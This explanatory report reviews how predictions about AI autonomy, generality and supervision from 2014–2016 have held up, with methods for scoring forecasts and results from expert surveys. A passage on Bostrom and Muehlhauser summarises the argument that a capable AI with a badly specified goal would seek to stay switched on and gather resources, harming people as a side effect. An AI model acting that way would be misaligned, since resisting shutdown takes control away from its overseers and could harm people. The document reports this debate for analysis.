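# How well claims about AI autonomy made in 2014–2016 have aged

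## What AI could do in 2014–2016 and what people were arguing about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as recognising a face, following speech or planning a route. It became front-page news between 2014 and 2016, as one family of methods, deep learning, made progress on problems that researchers had struggled with for many years. Scientists, company leaders and journalists made widely varying predictions about what would come next, including how many different jobs a single system would be able to do, how far machines would act on their own, and how much human supervision they would need.

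Ten years is long enough to check many of those claims. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) appoints a new panel of experts every five years. The panel that reported in November 2026 concluded that few people had foreseen, even five years earlier, where AI would stand (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Powerful general-purpose AI tools did not exist in 2014. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, said they had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

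### How the systems of the time learned

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum (or, in the most popular design, zero if the sum is negative). In a program that sorts photographs, pixel values go in at the bottom and a score for each possible answer, say "house", "car", "person" or "pet", comes out at the top. What the network can do depends on its weights, not on hand-written rules for what a car looks like. A typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights, according to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of the method who reviewed it for *Nature*. A "deep" network has many layers, perhaps 5 to 20 at the time.

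Engineers mostly set the weights by supervised learning, which uses labelled data, or examples to which people have already attached the right answer. There could be hundreds of millions of these examples. The program runs a small batch of labelled photographs through the network and measures how far the scores are from the labels. It then works backwards from the top layer to find, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and by how much. It moves each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the error, to w − η × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small step size. The program repeats this, batch after batch, until the average error stops falling. The engineers then test the network on photographs not used in training.

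With deep networks, engineers no longer had to work out by hand which features of an image mattered. LeCun and colleagues gave the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against a similar background may look almost alike. Older programs could classify such images correctly only if a specialist had designed a good set of features. A deep network learns the features during training. Its lowest layer typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and higher ones to parts of objects.

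Deep learning worked best on images and speech. In 2012 a deep network almost halved the error rate for recognising objects in photographs, and Android phones were already using deep networks to recognise speech. By 2016 computers could beat people at some narrowly defined visual classification tasks, according to AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report in the Stanford series. By then Google was receiving a fifth of its mobile searches by voice.

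In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward, such as a win or points in a game, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to reward become more likely. It doesn't need to be given the correct answers. Researchers had worked on the idea for decades without much practical success, and the AI100 panel said deep networks gave it a "shot in the arm". The best-known example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's laboratory DeepMind. DeepMind first trained it on a database of games by human experts, then had it play many games against itself. From 9 to 15 March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, the strongest player of the previous decade, in Seoul, and won four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive said the result came "a decade earlier than many predicted" (Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*).

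### One system, one task

AlphaGo could only play Go, and such narrowness was typical of AI systems at the time. A speech recogniser, for example, could not label photographs. The AI100 panel wrote that each application took years of specialised research and "careful, unique construction", and that it knew of no general-purpose AI. Speakers at a February 2015 Council on Foreign Relations discussion, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans and Robots in the Economy*, had similarly said that progress had sped up in the previous couple of years, but that AI solved specific tasks and lacked common sense and dexterity. Robots lagged furthest behind. Large collections of labelled photographs existed, but comparable data for grasping and handling objects were far harder to gather.

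Cars were the most visible exception to the idea of AI as something inside a phone. In 2004 the research agency of the US Defense Department held a race for driverless vehicles in the desert, and no team finished. Carmakers added automation gradually, with parking assistance from 2003, adaptive cruise control in North America from 2005 and automatic lane changing on highways from 2015. Google instead tried to automate all of the driving. Its test cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles by 2016, and the AI100 panel described them as needing no human input, although Google still put drivers in them who could take over. Tesla sent a software update to cars that customers already owned. These could then steer themselves in some conditions, but the person at the wheel had to stay alert and step in when something went wrong. The weakness of this arrangement is that people pay less attention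 the better the car drives. News of the first death in a car operating this way came in June 2016.

### Generality, autonomy and supervision

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, complained that "think" and "intelligence" were "suitcase words", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's phrase for words into which people pack many meanings (Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*). Much of the argument in those years came from such words. The AI100 panel broke "intelligence" into parts when it wrote that a calculator and a human brain differ in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality". That list separates autonomy from generality, and a system can have a lot of one without much of the other.

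A system's generality is the range of tasks it can do without people rebuilding it for each one. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could not play draughts.

Autonomy covers two things that are easy to confuse. Operational autonomy means carrying out an assigned task without human intervention. Self-directed goals are aims that a system pursues although its operator did not set them, or that it sustains over time by itself. A thermostat has full operational autonomy, since it can run the heating all winter untouched, but it has no self-directed goals, because somebody chose the temperature it holds. A chess program is a slightly harder case. It picks its own moves, and on the way to checkmate it may go after a pawn that no programmer ever mentioned. But its programmers set the goal of winning, and it has no aims once the game ends. How far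 such intermediate aims could go in a much more capable system was one of the main points in dispute.

Supervision, too, comes in two forms. Supervision in training means the human labels or corrections a system needs in order to learn, and supervision in use means the human watching, checking or approval it needs while it works. A car that keeps its lane on a motorway may depend on both, with people marking lane lines and other vehicles in thousands of training images and a driver watching the road, ready to brake. Reducing the need for one form does not necessarily reduce the need for the other. Speech recognition, for example, took a great deal of human labelling to build, but then ran on millions of phones with nobody checking each sentence.

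### The public quarrel

In the summer of 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would be far more intelligent than people and might wipe out humanity. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies this danger, summarized the argument in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. The argument starts with a machine that can do most human jobs and that plans and acts to reach some goal, such as winning an election. Human values are hard to pin down, so the goal will probably leave out something that people care about. Staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system will tend to seek both. The harm to people comes as a side effect, and the machine doesn't have to "wake up" or hate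 anyone to cause it. Muehlhauser added that he and Bostrom expected such machines later than most AI scientists did.

The public heard shorter versions of these arguments. In August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. On 24 October, he guessed in answer to an audience question at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat (Live Science's *Elon Musk*, 2014). At the same event he said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," and called for regulators to oversee the technology (Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). One headline that followed began *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*.

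On 2 December the physicist Stephen Hawking, asked about the new software that helped him write and speak, said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that it would redesign itself ever faster and that humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot, who thought that people would stay in charge "for a decently long time".

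Several researchers, including Brooks, thought the fears were misplaced. "I say, relax. Chill," he wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He said recent advances let machines tell whether a picture shows a cat, or notice from sensor readings that a part of a jet engine is about to fail, but that a being with a will of its own was still an enormous step away. In a passage that Wei (2014) quoted in *Human-level AI always 25 years away*, Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years." In a video that The Robot Report quoted, he called AI systems "very narrow tools" without any intentionality.

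Brooks and Muehlhauser disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both thought the systems of 2014 were simple, and neither expected a spontaneously evil machine. Brooks argued that volition was very far off. That is a good reply to talk of demons, but it only partly answers Muehlhauser's argument, which depends on a capable planner with a badly specified goal rather than on volition. They still disagreed about whether dangerous aims can arise from an ordinary assigned task, and about how long it would take to build a system general enough for the question to matter.

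The open letters of 2015 used wording that people on different sides of this could sign. The first, dated 11 January, asked for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories. Signatories included Bostrom, Musk, Hawking, the three founders of DeepMind and the president of the main American association of AI researchers. Four days later Musk gave $10 million for research grants along these lines, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In July a second letter, again through the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on offensive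 autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Press coverage of AI was more optimistic overall than its most alarming headlines. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid crowd workers to mark the hopes and fears in more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots, drawn from thirty years of *New York Times* articles up to 2016. The share of articles that mentioned AI had risen steeply since late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Fear of losing control of AI grew to more than triple its 1980s share of AI articles, but this finding is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if even one of three workers had marked it, and when they tested that rule on paragraphs about military uses, about one mark in five was wrong.

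### Who was speaking

The claims came from six rough groups: AI researchers who answered surveys about when machines would match people, individual academics such as Brooks, company leaders such as Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, philosophers such as Bostrom, journalists, and the AI100 panel. The groups overlap. Brooks was an emeritus professor, the founder of the robot maker Rethink Robotics, and a member of the AI100 panel. LeCun worked for Facebook and Hinton for Google while both held university posts. Hawking, probably the most widely quoted, fits none of them.

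The AI100 panel was the most deliberate attempt of the period to say what experts expected. It grew out of a group on the long-term future of AI that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the same American association, convened in 2008–09. According to AI100, the questions proved too large for one study, so he proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. The endowment is meant to keep the programme going for as long as Stanford exists (Horvitz, 2016, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*).

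Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel, which had 17 members. It began work in the autumn of 2015 and reported in September 2016. Besides Stone, twelve members came from universities: Erik Brynjolfsson and Julie Shah (MIT), Ryan Calo (Washington), Greg Hager (Johns Hopkins), Julia Hirschberg (Columbia), Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan (Indian Institute of Technology Bombay), Sarit Kraus (Bar-Ilan), Kevin Leyton-Brown (British Columbia), David Parkes (Harvard), William Press (Texas), AnnaLee Saxenian (Berkeley) and Milind Tambe (Southern California). The other four were Brooks, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research and Astro Teller of X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. Most members were AI researchers, and some were scholars of law, policy and economics. None came from DeepMind, and the three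 people who wrote the *Nature* review did not take part.

A standing committee under Barbara Grosz had asked the panel to look about fifteen years ahead, to 2030, and to consider daily life in a typical North American city. It chose this focus because cities elsewhere vary so much and a first panel could cover only a limited range. The panel covered eight areas: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. The committee hoped that later readers would find the report "useful for both its failures and successes in accurately predicting" the course of AI. The focus on city life excluded military uses, though the committee said this was no judgement on their importance. The panel therefore made no forecasts about autonomous weapons, the subject of an open letter a few months before its work began.

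## How to choose old claims and make them checkable

Most claims from 2014–2016 have no clear time frame, and many don't describe a clear event. A scorer has to supply what is missing, but in 2026 already knows how things turned out. It is safest to work in a fixed order and make each decision from the old text alone, before looking at the result. The scorer first collects claims by a rule set in advance, then copies the exact wording, date and speaker, splits compound claims, and separates descriptions of the time from predictions. Next, the scorer fixes the horizon (the date or span within which the thing should or should not happen) and the resolution criterion (the observable fact that decides the verdict). The last steps are to give the verdict and record how certain it is.

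### Collecting the claims

A good rule for choosing claims specifies the documents and the kind of sentence, such as "every sentence about the future in AI100's pages on home robots". Choosing "famous predictions about AI" would over-represent failures, because predictions often become famous by failing. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. This includes dated milestones, scenarios (cheap human-level AI would cause mass unemployment), plans (someone could build AI by scanning a brain) and general statements about the field, including claims that AI is impossible. A collection limited to dated milestones would leave out many sceptics, who often gave no dates.

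Memory is a poor way to collect old claims. About three years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the blogger den Hengst recalled that nobody had seemed aware that such a win was possible. He was then surprised to find Go discussed in a chapter on the future in a 2012 book on reinforcement learning. A list drawn up from memory would have missed that book. Such lists tend to include only spectacular errors and omit dull, sensible forecasts, such as AI100's view that widely used vehicles in 2030 would probably look and work much like those of 2016. Even a good selection rule cannot correct for journalists' choices of whom to quote, which limits any comparison between groups of speakers.

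### Wording, splitting and tense

Forecasts about Go show why a claim's exact wording matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) appeared on the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win over a professional. It quoted a researcher as saying that "many experts were not expecting AI to crack Go in the next decade", then restated this as most researchers having expected that close to a decade could pass. The quotation gives only a lower limit, which someone who expected a fifty-year wait could accept, while the restatement estimates the wait itself. By the time den Hengst wrote, the forecast was remembered as "a couple of decades".

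Hindsight usually leads people to believe that they saw an outcome coming. With Go, the opposite seems to have happened, and the wait people remembered expecting grew longer as the story improved. Comparing a recollection with a text from before the event reveals both distortions. A recollection is some evidence that people held a view, but it can't supply the exact wording needed for scoring. As a safeguard for his own forecasts, Rodney Brooks has never changed the text or dates of the predictions he published on 1 January 2018, and he adds his comments in a separate column, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

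Many sentences contain more than one claim, and each claim needs its own entry. The AI100 panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that such machines were unlikely in the near future. That is a description and a prediction, and each covers both goals and intent, which are separate properties because a program might keep up a goal for months without having anything worth calling intent.

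Splitting can also go too far. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage scored predictions he had made a year earlier. Two concerned the best median score that a learning system would reach across a set of Atari games, where 100% is the score of a professional game tester. He gave 80% confidence to a score between 300% and 500%, and 60% to one between 400% and 500%. A result of 434% made both true, so they count as two successes, but they are hardly two independent pieces of evidence. He chose not to split another forecast into one about mean and one about median performance, because he did not want to favour himself.

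Scorers also need to separate descriptions from predictions, because a description that was accurate when written does not become wrong when the world changes. The AI100 panel was describing 2016 when it wrote that each application required years of specialised research, so later models that do many tasks after one round of training do not make that claim false. The panel did make a prediction when it wrote that technical limits and costs would confine home robots to "narrowly defined applications for the foreseeable future".

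When an argument contains no explicit prediction, Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for its most reasonable falsifiable version. They also warn against the old debating trick of stretching an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own. One of their examples is the philosopher John Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem in logic that AI is impossible. It is hard to see what observation would test that. They extract the weaker prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI, and accept that an author may reject their version of his claim.

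### Horizon and criterion

AI100's report often uses phrases like "near future", "foreseeable future" and "soon". If something the panel thought unlikely in the near future arrived in 2025, a defender could say that "near" meant five years, and a critic could say that it meant the whole period up to 2030. The scorer should settle the meaning beforehand. If a document sets its own period, as AI100's does with 2030, the end of that period is a natural outer limit. For looser phrases, it is best to choose a short and a long reading in advance, and to report both if they lead to different verdicts. Reading "near future" as five years in one entry and fourteen in another is a sign that the scorer has fitted the time limit to the result.

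The criterion is similarly weak when it doesn't separate what is feasible from what is in wide use. The AI100 panel separated them when it wrote that it did not expect flying quadcopters to become a common means of transport by 2030 "(although prototypes exist today)". In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that confusing these stages is a main cause of bad forecasts. By his estimate, a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and software typically takes another twenty or more to spread. Linux, begun in 1991, was known to every computer science graduate student within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. His numbers are rules of thumb drawn from examples he chose, and general-purpose AI tools have spread much faster since 2021, but the distinction between feasibility and wide use is still sound.

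Sometimes a scorer has to adapt the original criterion to a development that nobody foresaw when it was written. Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not operate in fifty large US cities before 2028, and by "driverless" he meant without human control. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services in which a remote operator can step in. He made this change openly, and it makes his prediction easier to refute because more services now count. An unannounced change that made the prediction harder to refute would be a reason to distrust the score.

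### Giving a verdict

Six verdicts cover the cases. "Too early" and "too late" describe the date in the claim, not the date of the event.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The event met the criterion within the horizon. For a claim that something would not happen, the horizon passed without it. |
| Too early | The thing came later than claimed, or the horizon has passed and it has not come. |
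| Too late | The thing came sooner than claimed. |
| Wrong in kind | Something came that goes by the same name or fills the same role, but it differs from what the claim described. |
| Too vague to score | No observable fact would count against the claim on any reasonable reading. |
| Still open | The horizon has not passed and nothing has yet settled the claim. |

Flying cars are a good example of "wrong in kind". In 2018, Brooks used "flying car" to mean a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly. Companies now use the term for electric multi-rotor helicopters without wheels. He uses his own label, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what was promised but turn out to be something else, often because people are doing part of the work out of sight.

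Marking claims "still open" affects optimists and sceptics differently. If an optimist predicts that something will happen by 2030 and a sceptic predicts that it won't, the optimist can be proved right early, but the sceptic can't be proved right until the deadline. In mid-2026 Brooks marked two of his robotics predictions for "no earlier than 2028" as correct because he had seen no real progress in more than eight years. He will probably turn out to be right, but on a strict reading both stay open until 2028.

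Vague claims are easy to reward by accident, because a claim that could not have failed looks like a success. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling progress in AI*, complained that people who made claims about the pace of AI rarely gave enough detail for anyone to test them systematically. Other claims sound bolder than they are. Armstrong and colleagues discuss a proof by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof is compatible with a machine that beats every human at everything a human will ever encounter, so it rules out almost nothing, even though it may first seem to rule out AI. A useful test is to write down, before checking a claim, one outcome that would have made it false. If nobody can think of one, the claim is too vague to score. Safe claims are a milder version of the same problem. Brundage gave a 95% probability to there being no human-level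 AI by the end of 2017, scored the claim as true and called it a "freebie".

The last step is to record how confident the scorer is in the verdict. Confidence is high when the evidence is good and every reasonable criterion gives the same verdict, and low when the verdict depends on the criterion. A second scorer helps, preferably someone other than the person who made the prediction. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Brundage asked specialists to help him score his forecasts. He had forecast "impressive" progress in transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to help with another) at 70% confidence, and he marked himself wrong after hearing from an expert.

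### Robot hands in the home, "perhaps around 2025"

The AI100 panel noted in September 2016 that cheap, safe robot arms had reached hundreds of research laboratories in the previous three years. The arms had led to new research on manipulation, the grasping and handling of objects, which the panel said "will eventually be applicable in the home, perhaps around 2025".

The part about laboratories is a description rather than a prediction. A claim that something will happen "eventually" can't be proved wrong, so only the date can be scored. Allowing a year on each side turns "around 2025" into 2024–2026. "Applicable" is harder to make checkable, because it could mean that a prototype works, that a product is on sale, or that homes commonly have one.

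For the first of these, a fair criterion is that a robot does an ordinary chore with its hands, controlled by its own software. 钟 (2026) reports in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that a robot from the company Figure washed dishes autonomously at the start of 2026. On that evidence the verdict is "right", with medium confidence because a company's demonstration may show its best attempt. Brooks, who sat on the panel, says that the "homes" in such demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people, and that no laboratory has yet shown a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter. His test is more about moving around than handling objects, and he has a public record of pessimism to defend. But if the criterion requires a lived-in home, the verdict changes to "too early".

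The panel was right if the test is only whether a product is on sale. Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that the Norwegian-American company 1X offers a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, and that the first deliveries to US homes are due in late 2026. In April, Bah (2026) described NEO in *Dezeen In Depth features an America's first mail-order servant robot* as the first servant robot that Americans could order by mail.

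The claim is hard to judge because a person may be doing the housework. NEO works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). 钟 says the business plan is to let the AI handle some tasks while people handle the rest remotely, so that the robot can get into homes early and collect data there. Autonomy is a bigger obstacle than hardware. Each hand, with its wrist, can move in 25 independent ways, compared with 27 for a human hand, and has sensors that detect when a grape is slipping. But Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could manage everyday chores. If the product must do the work by itself, the claim was too early. One could also argue for "wrong in kind", since buyers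 are partly getting a remote cleaning service.

The third criterion is easy to judge. By an industry estimate in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), about 20,000 humanoid robots were installed worldwide in 2025, but only a few thousand were working. Most of the others had been bought for entertainment. The estimate comes from the founder of a robotics company and may be well off, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the verdict. Robots that clean floors are common, and a company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million of them into homes, but they don't handle objects. The verdict is "too early", with high confidence, though it is rather unfair because the panel never said that such robots would be common.

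Whether the claim was right or too early depends on which criterion is used, and the panel didn't specify one. The most reasonable reading seems to lie between the first two criteria, requiring the research to be useful in real homes, with the robot doing the handling. By that standard the claim was too early, though not by much if one chore in a demonstration kitchen is a guide. Confidence in that verdict is low, and "perhaps" should soften it further.

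### Go and the time ratio

In early 2014 the best Go programs played like very strong amateurs. One of them, Crazy Stone, had convincingly beaten a top professional, but only with a four-stone handicap. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who worked on a rival program, explained in *Go-bot, go* (2014) how these systems chose a move. Positions in Go are very hard to evaluate, so the program played out huge numbers of semi-random games from the current position and favoured moves that led to wins. This method had brought rapid gains from about 2005, but progress had slowed. The researchers believed that programs would "eventually" match the grandmasters. Programs did so within two years, but the claim is too vague to score because it would have been equally correct if they had taken until 2080.

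The better-known forecast was that victory was about ten years off. In May 2014 *Wired* published an article on computer Go that featured Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone. Drawing on that article, the online magazine Big Think said experts thought computer dominance was "at least 10 years out". It named none of these experts, so a scorer can assess the claim as Big Think reported it, but not the view of Coulom or any other programmer. Most other versions date from after AlphaGo's first win. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* said that nobody had expected such progress for "another ten years or so", and a Go player quoted by Scientific American remembered the same figure. Their agreement with Big Think is reassuring, but both are recollections.

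For a dated forecast of something that has since happened, the time ratio is the predicted wait divided by the actual wait:

R = (predicted date − date of claim) / (actual date − date of claim)

A ratio of 1 means the event happened when predicted, a higher ratio means it happened sooner, and a lower ratio means it happened later. For a prediction of ten years, counted from May 2014, the ratio depends on what counts as beating top players.

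| Event | Date | Actual wait | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, the European champion | October 2015 | 17 months | 7.1 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 22 months | 5.5 |
| AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world number one | May 2017 | 36 months | 3.3 |

The match against Lee Sedol fits the wording best, and it gives a ratio of 120 ÷ 22, or about 5.5. Because Big Think wrote "at least", all three figures are minimums. The verdict is "too late" in every row, so confidence in it can be high, even though the size of the error depends on the event chosen.

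The ratio can be similar for two forecasts whose errors in years are very different. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". It took about 19 years, so his ratio is 5.3, almost the same as for the 2014 forecast, although he was wrong by some 81 years and the 2014 experts by about eight. (Smithsonian Magazine, which quoted him after AlphaGo's success, put the win "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule", without subtracting the years that had already passed.) Whether the two errors are equally bad depends on how the forecast is used; someone planning a career, for example, would care about the error in years.

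A scorer also has to know which statement is being scored, because the starting date changes the ratio. David Levy, an expert on computer games, wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been saying since 1994 that a program would reach world-champion level in about 2035. Measured from 1994, his ratio is 41 ÷ 22, or 1.9. If he was still saying it in 2014, the ratio for that statement is 21 ÷ 2, or more than 10. People who repeat an old date without revising it look worse each time, and they deserve to, because they had more evidence each time.

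Averaging ratios also takes care. If one forecast was five times too long (a ratio of 5) and another was five times too short (0.2), their ordinary average is 2.6, which suggests a strong tendency to expect things too late. The geometric mean, the square root of 5 × 0.2, is 1, which is the sensible answer because the two errors cancel out.

### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is for forecasts that state a probability. For each one, take the gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. The score is the average over all N forecasts:

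Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here is how three of Brundage's forecasts for 2017 score. He gave an 80% chance to the wider Atari range, which was true and scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. He gave a 90% chance that no human would beat AlphaGo, which was also true and scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. He gave a 70% chance to superhuman play at the difficult game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which was false and scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is 0.18, and nearly all of it comes from the *Montezuma's Revenge* forecast.

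Brundage's published score for the whole set was 0.22, slightly better than guessing. The formula gives 0.21 for the eleven forecasts he listed as true or false. He left out one whose deadline had not arrived and one that depended on another forecast coming true. The better-than-guessing result depends on three forecasts about Atari scores, which he counted as true although the winning systems had used far more computing power or more practice than earlier ones. Marc Bellemare, the specialist he consulted, thought none of the three would have come true with equal computing power. Scoring them as false raises the average to 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Brundage had not specified equal computing power in advance, so he was entitled to count them as true, and he told his readers about the problem.

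The Brier score therefore suits a batch of yes-or-no forecasts with stated probabilities and firm deadlines. Forecasting sites produce these routinely. For example, Adrian (2015) wrote a Metaculus question on Go that opened in December 2015, closed on 1 March 2016, before the match with Lee Sedol, and resolved on 15 March, the day of the last game. Many people also answered the same questions in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which Levermore later scored. Scoring a single forecast reveals much less, because an event given a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten.

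Public remarks from 2014–2016 usually give a date or no figure at all. For a remark like "ten years", a time ratio (the predicted wait divided by the actual wait) is better than a probability, which the scorer would have to invent. If the event has not happened yet, the ratio has only an upper limit. For a home robot that handles things by itself, the predicted wait was about nine years and more than ten have passed, so the ratio can be at most about 0.9, and this limit falls with each further year without one. Neither a ratio nor a probability suits "eventually", "never" or a claim about what sort of thing AI is, so the scorer has to give a verdict in words.

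## What surveys of AI researchers predicted, scored after ten years

Surveys are easier to score than most public remarks of the period because respondents had to give a date or a probability. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when machines would match people at most professions, and Oren Etzioni asked when machines would far surpass them. Nearly all of those answers are still unresolved. Katja Grace and her colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. The ten-year mark for those tasks passed in mid-2026, so the probabilities researchers gave them can now be checked against what happened.

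### When machines would match or surpass people

Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents chose the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. The table gives the median years.

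| Group | Replies | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 |
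| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 |

The pooled median of 2040 depends heavily on people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who sent 72 of the 170 replies and gave the earliest dates. The median among the most cited authors was 2050. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which two of the groups were drawn, and people in those groups probably replied more often because they knew who was asking. The mean for the 50% date was 2081, four decades after the median, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000.

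Only the date by which respondents gave a 10% chance of such a machine has passed. The pooled median for that date was 2022. No such machine existed then, but that is hardly evidence for or against a 10% forecast.

Respondents also ticked, from a list, the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by artificial neural networks with 39.6%, faster hardware with 37.3% and large datasets with 35.5%. The general-purpose tools of the 2020s came from combining the last three, and most respondents had not ticked all three. Strictly, the question is still open, since HLMI has not arrived and cognitive science may yet contribute.

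Etzioni, who sat on the AI100 panel, objected to Bostrom's reliance on surveys like this one and commissioned his own. In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, members honoured for long and significant contributions. The only question was when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect far above the best human brains "in practically every field". Eighty fellows replied, or 41%. According to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the timing of advanced AI, none of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

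Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that his poll could not show this because he had not asked about threats. Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most cited authors who answered him gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, though he regarded the danger as serious. He and Dafoe added that Etzioni's results would also have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Etzioni answered in November that both sides agreed the risk should be judged from data, and that "time will tell"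 on the rest.

Dafoe and Russell reasoned correctly that a belief about when something will arrive is not a belief about whether it will be dangerous. The poll is also weak as a forecast, because a fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 10 to 25 years and a 60% chance of it later would have ticked the same box as one who was certain it would take a century. The 7.5% is therefore a share of respondents (six people) and can't be used as a probability.

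As all 80 fellows predicted, the first of Etzioni's periods ended in March 2026 without a machine that fitted Bostrom's definition, which includes "general wisdom and social skills". The six who chose 10 to 25 years will be right if one appears by 2041. The 54 who chose a longer wait cannot be proved right before then, and the 20 who said "never" cannot be proved right at any date.

### Two ways of asking the same thing

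Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the largest survey of the period, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Differences between respondents and non-respondents were mostly small, but non-respondents averaged more citations, about 4,500 against 2,700.

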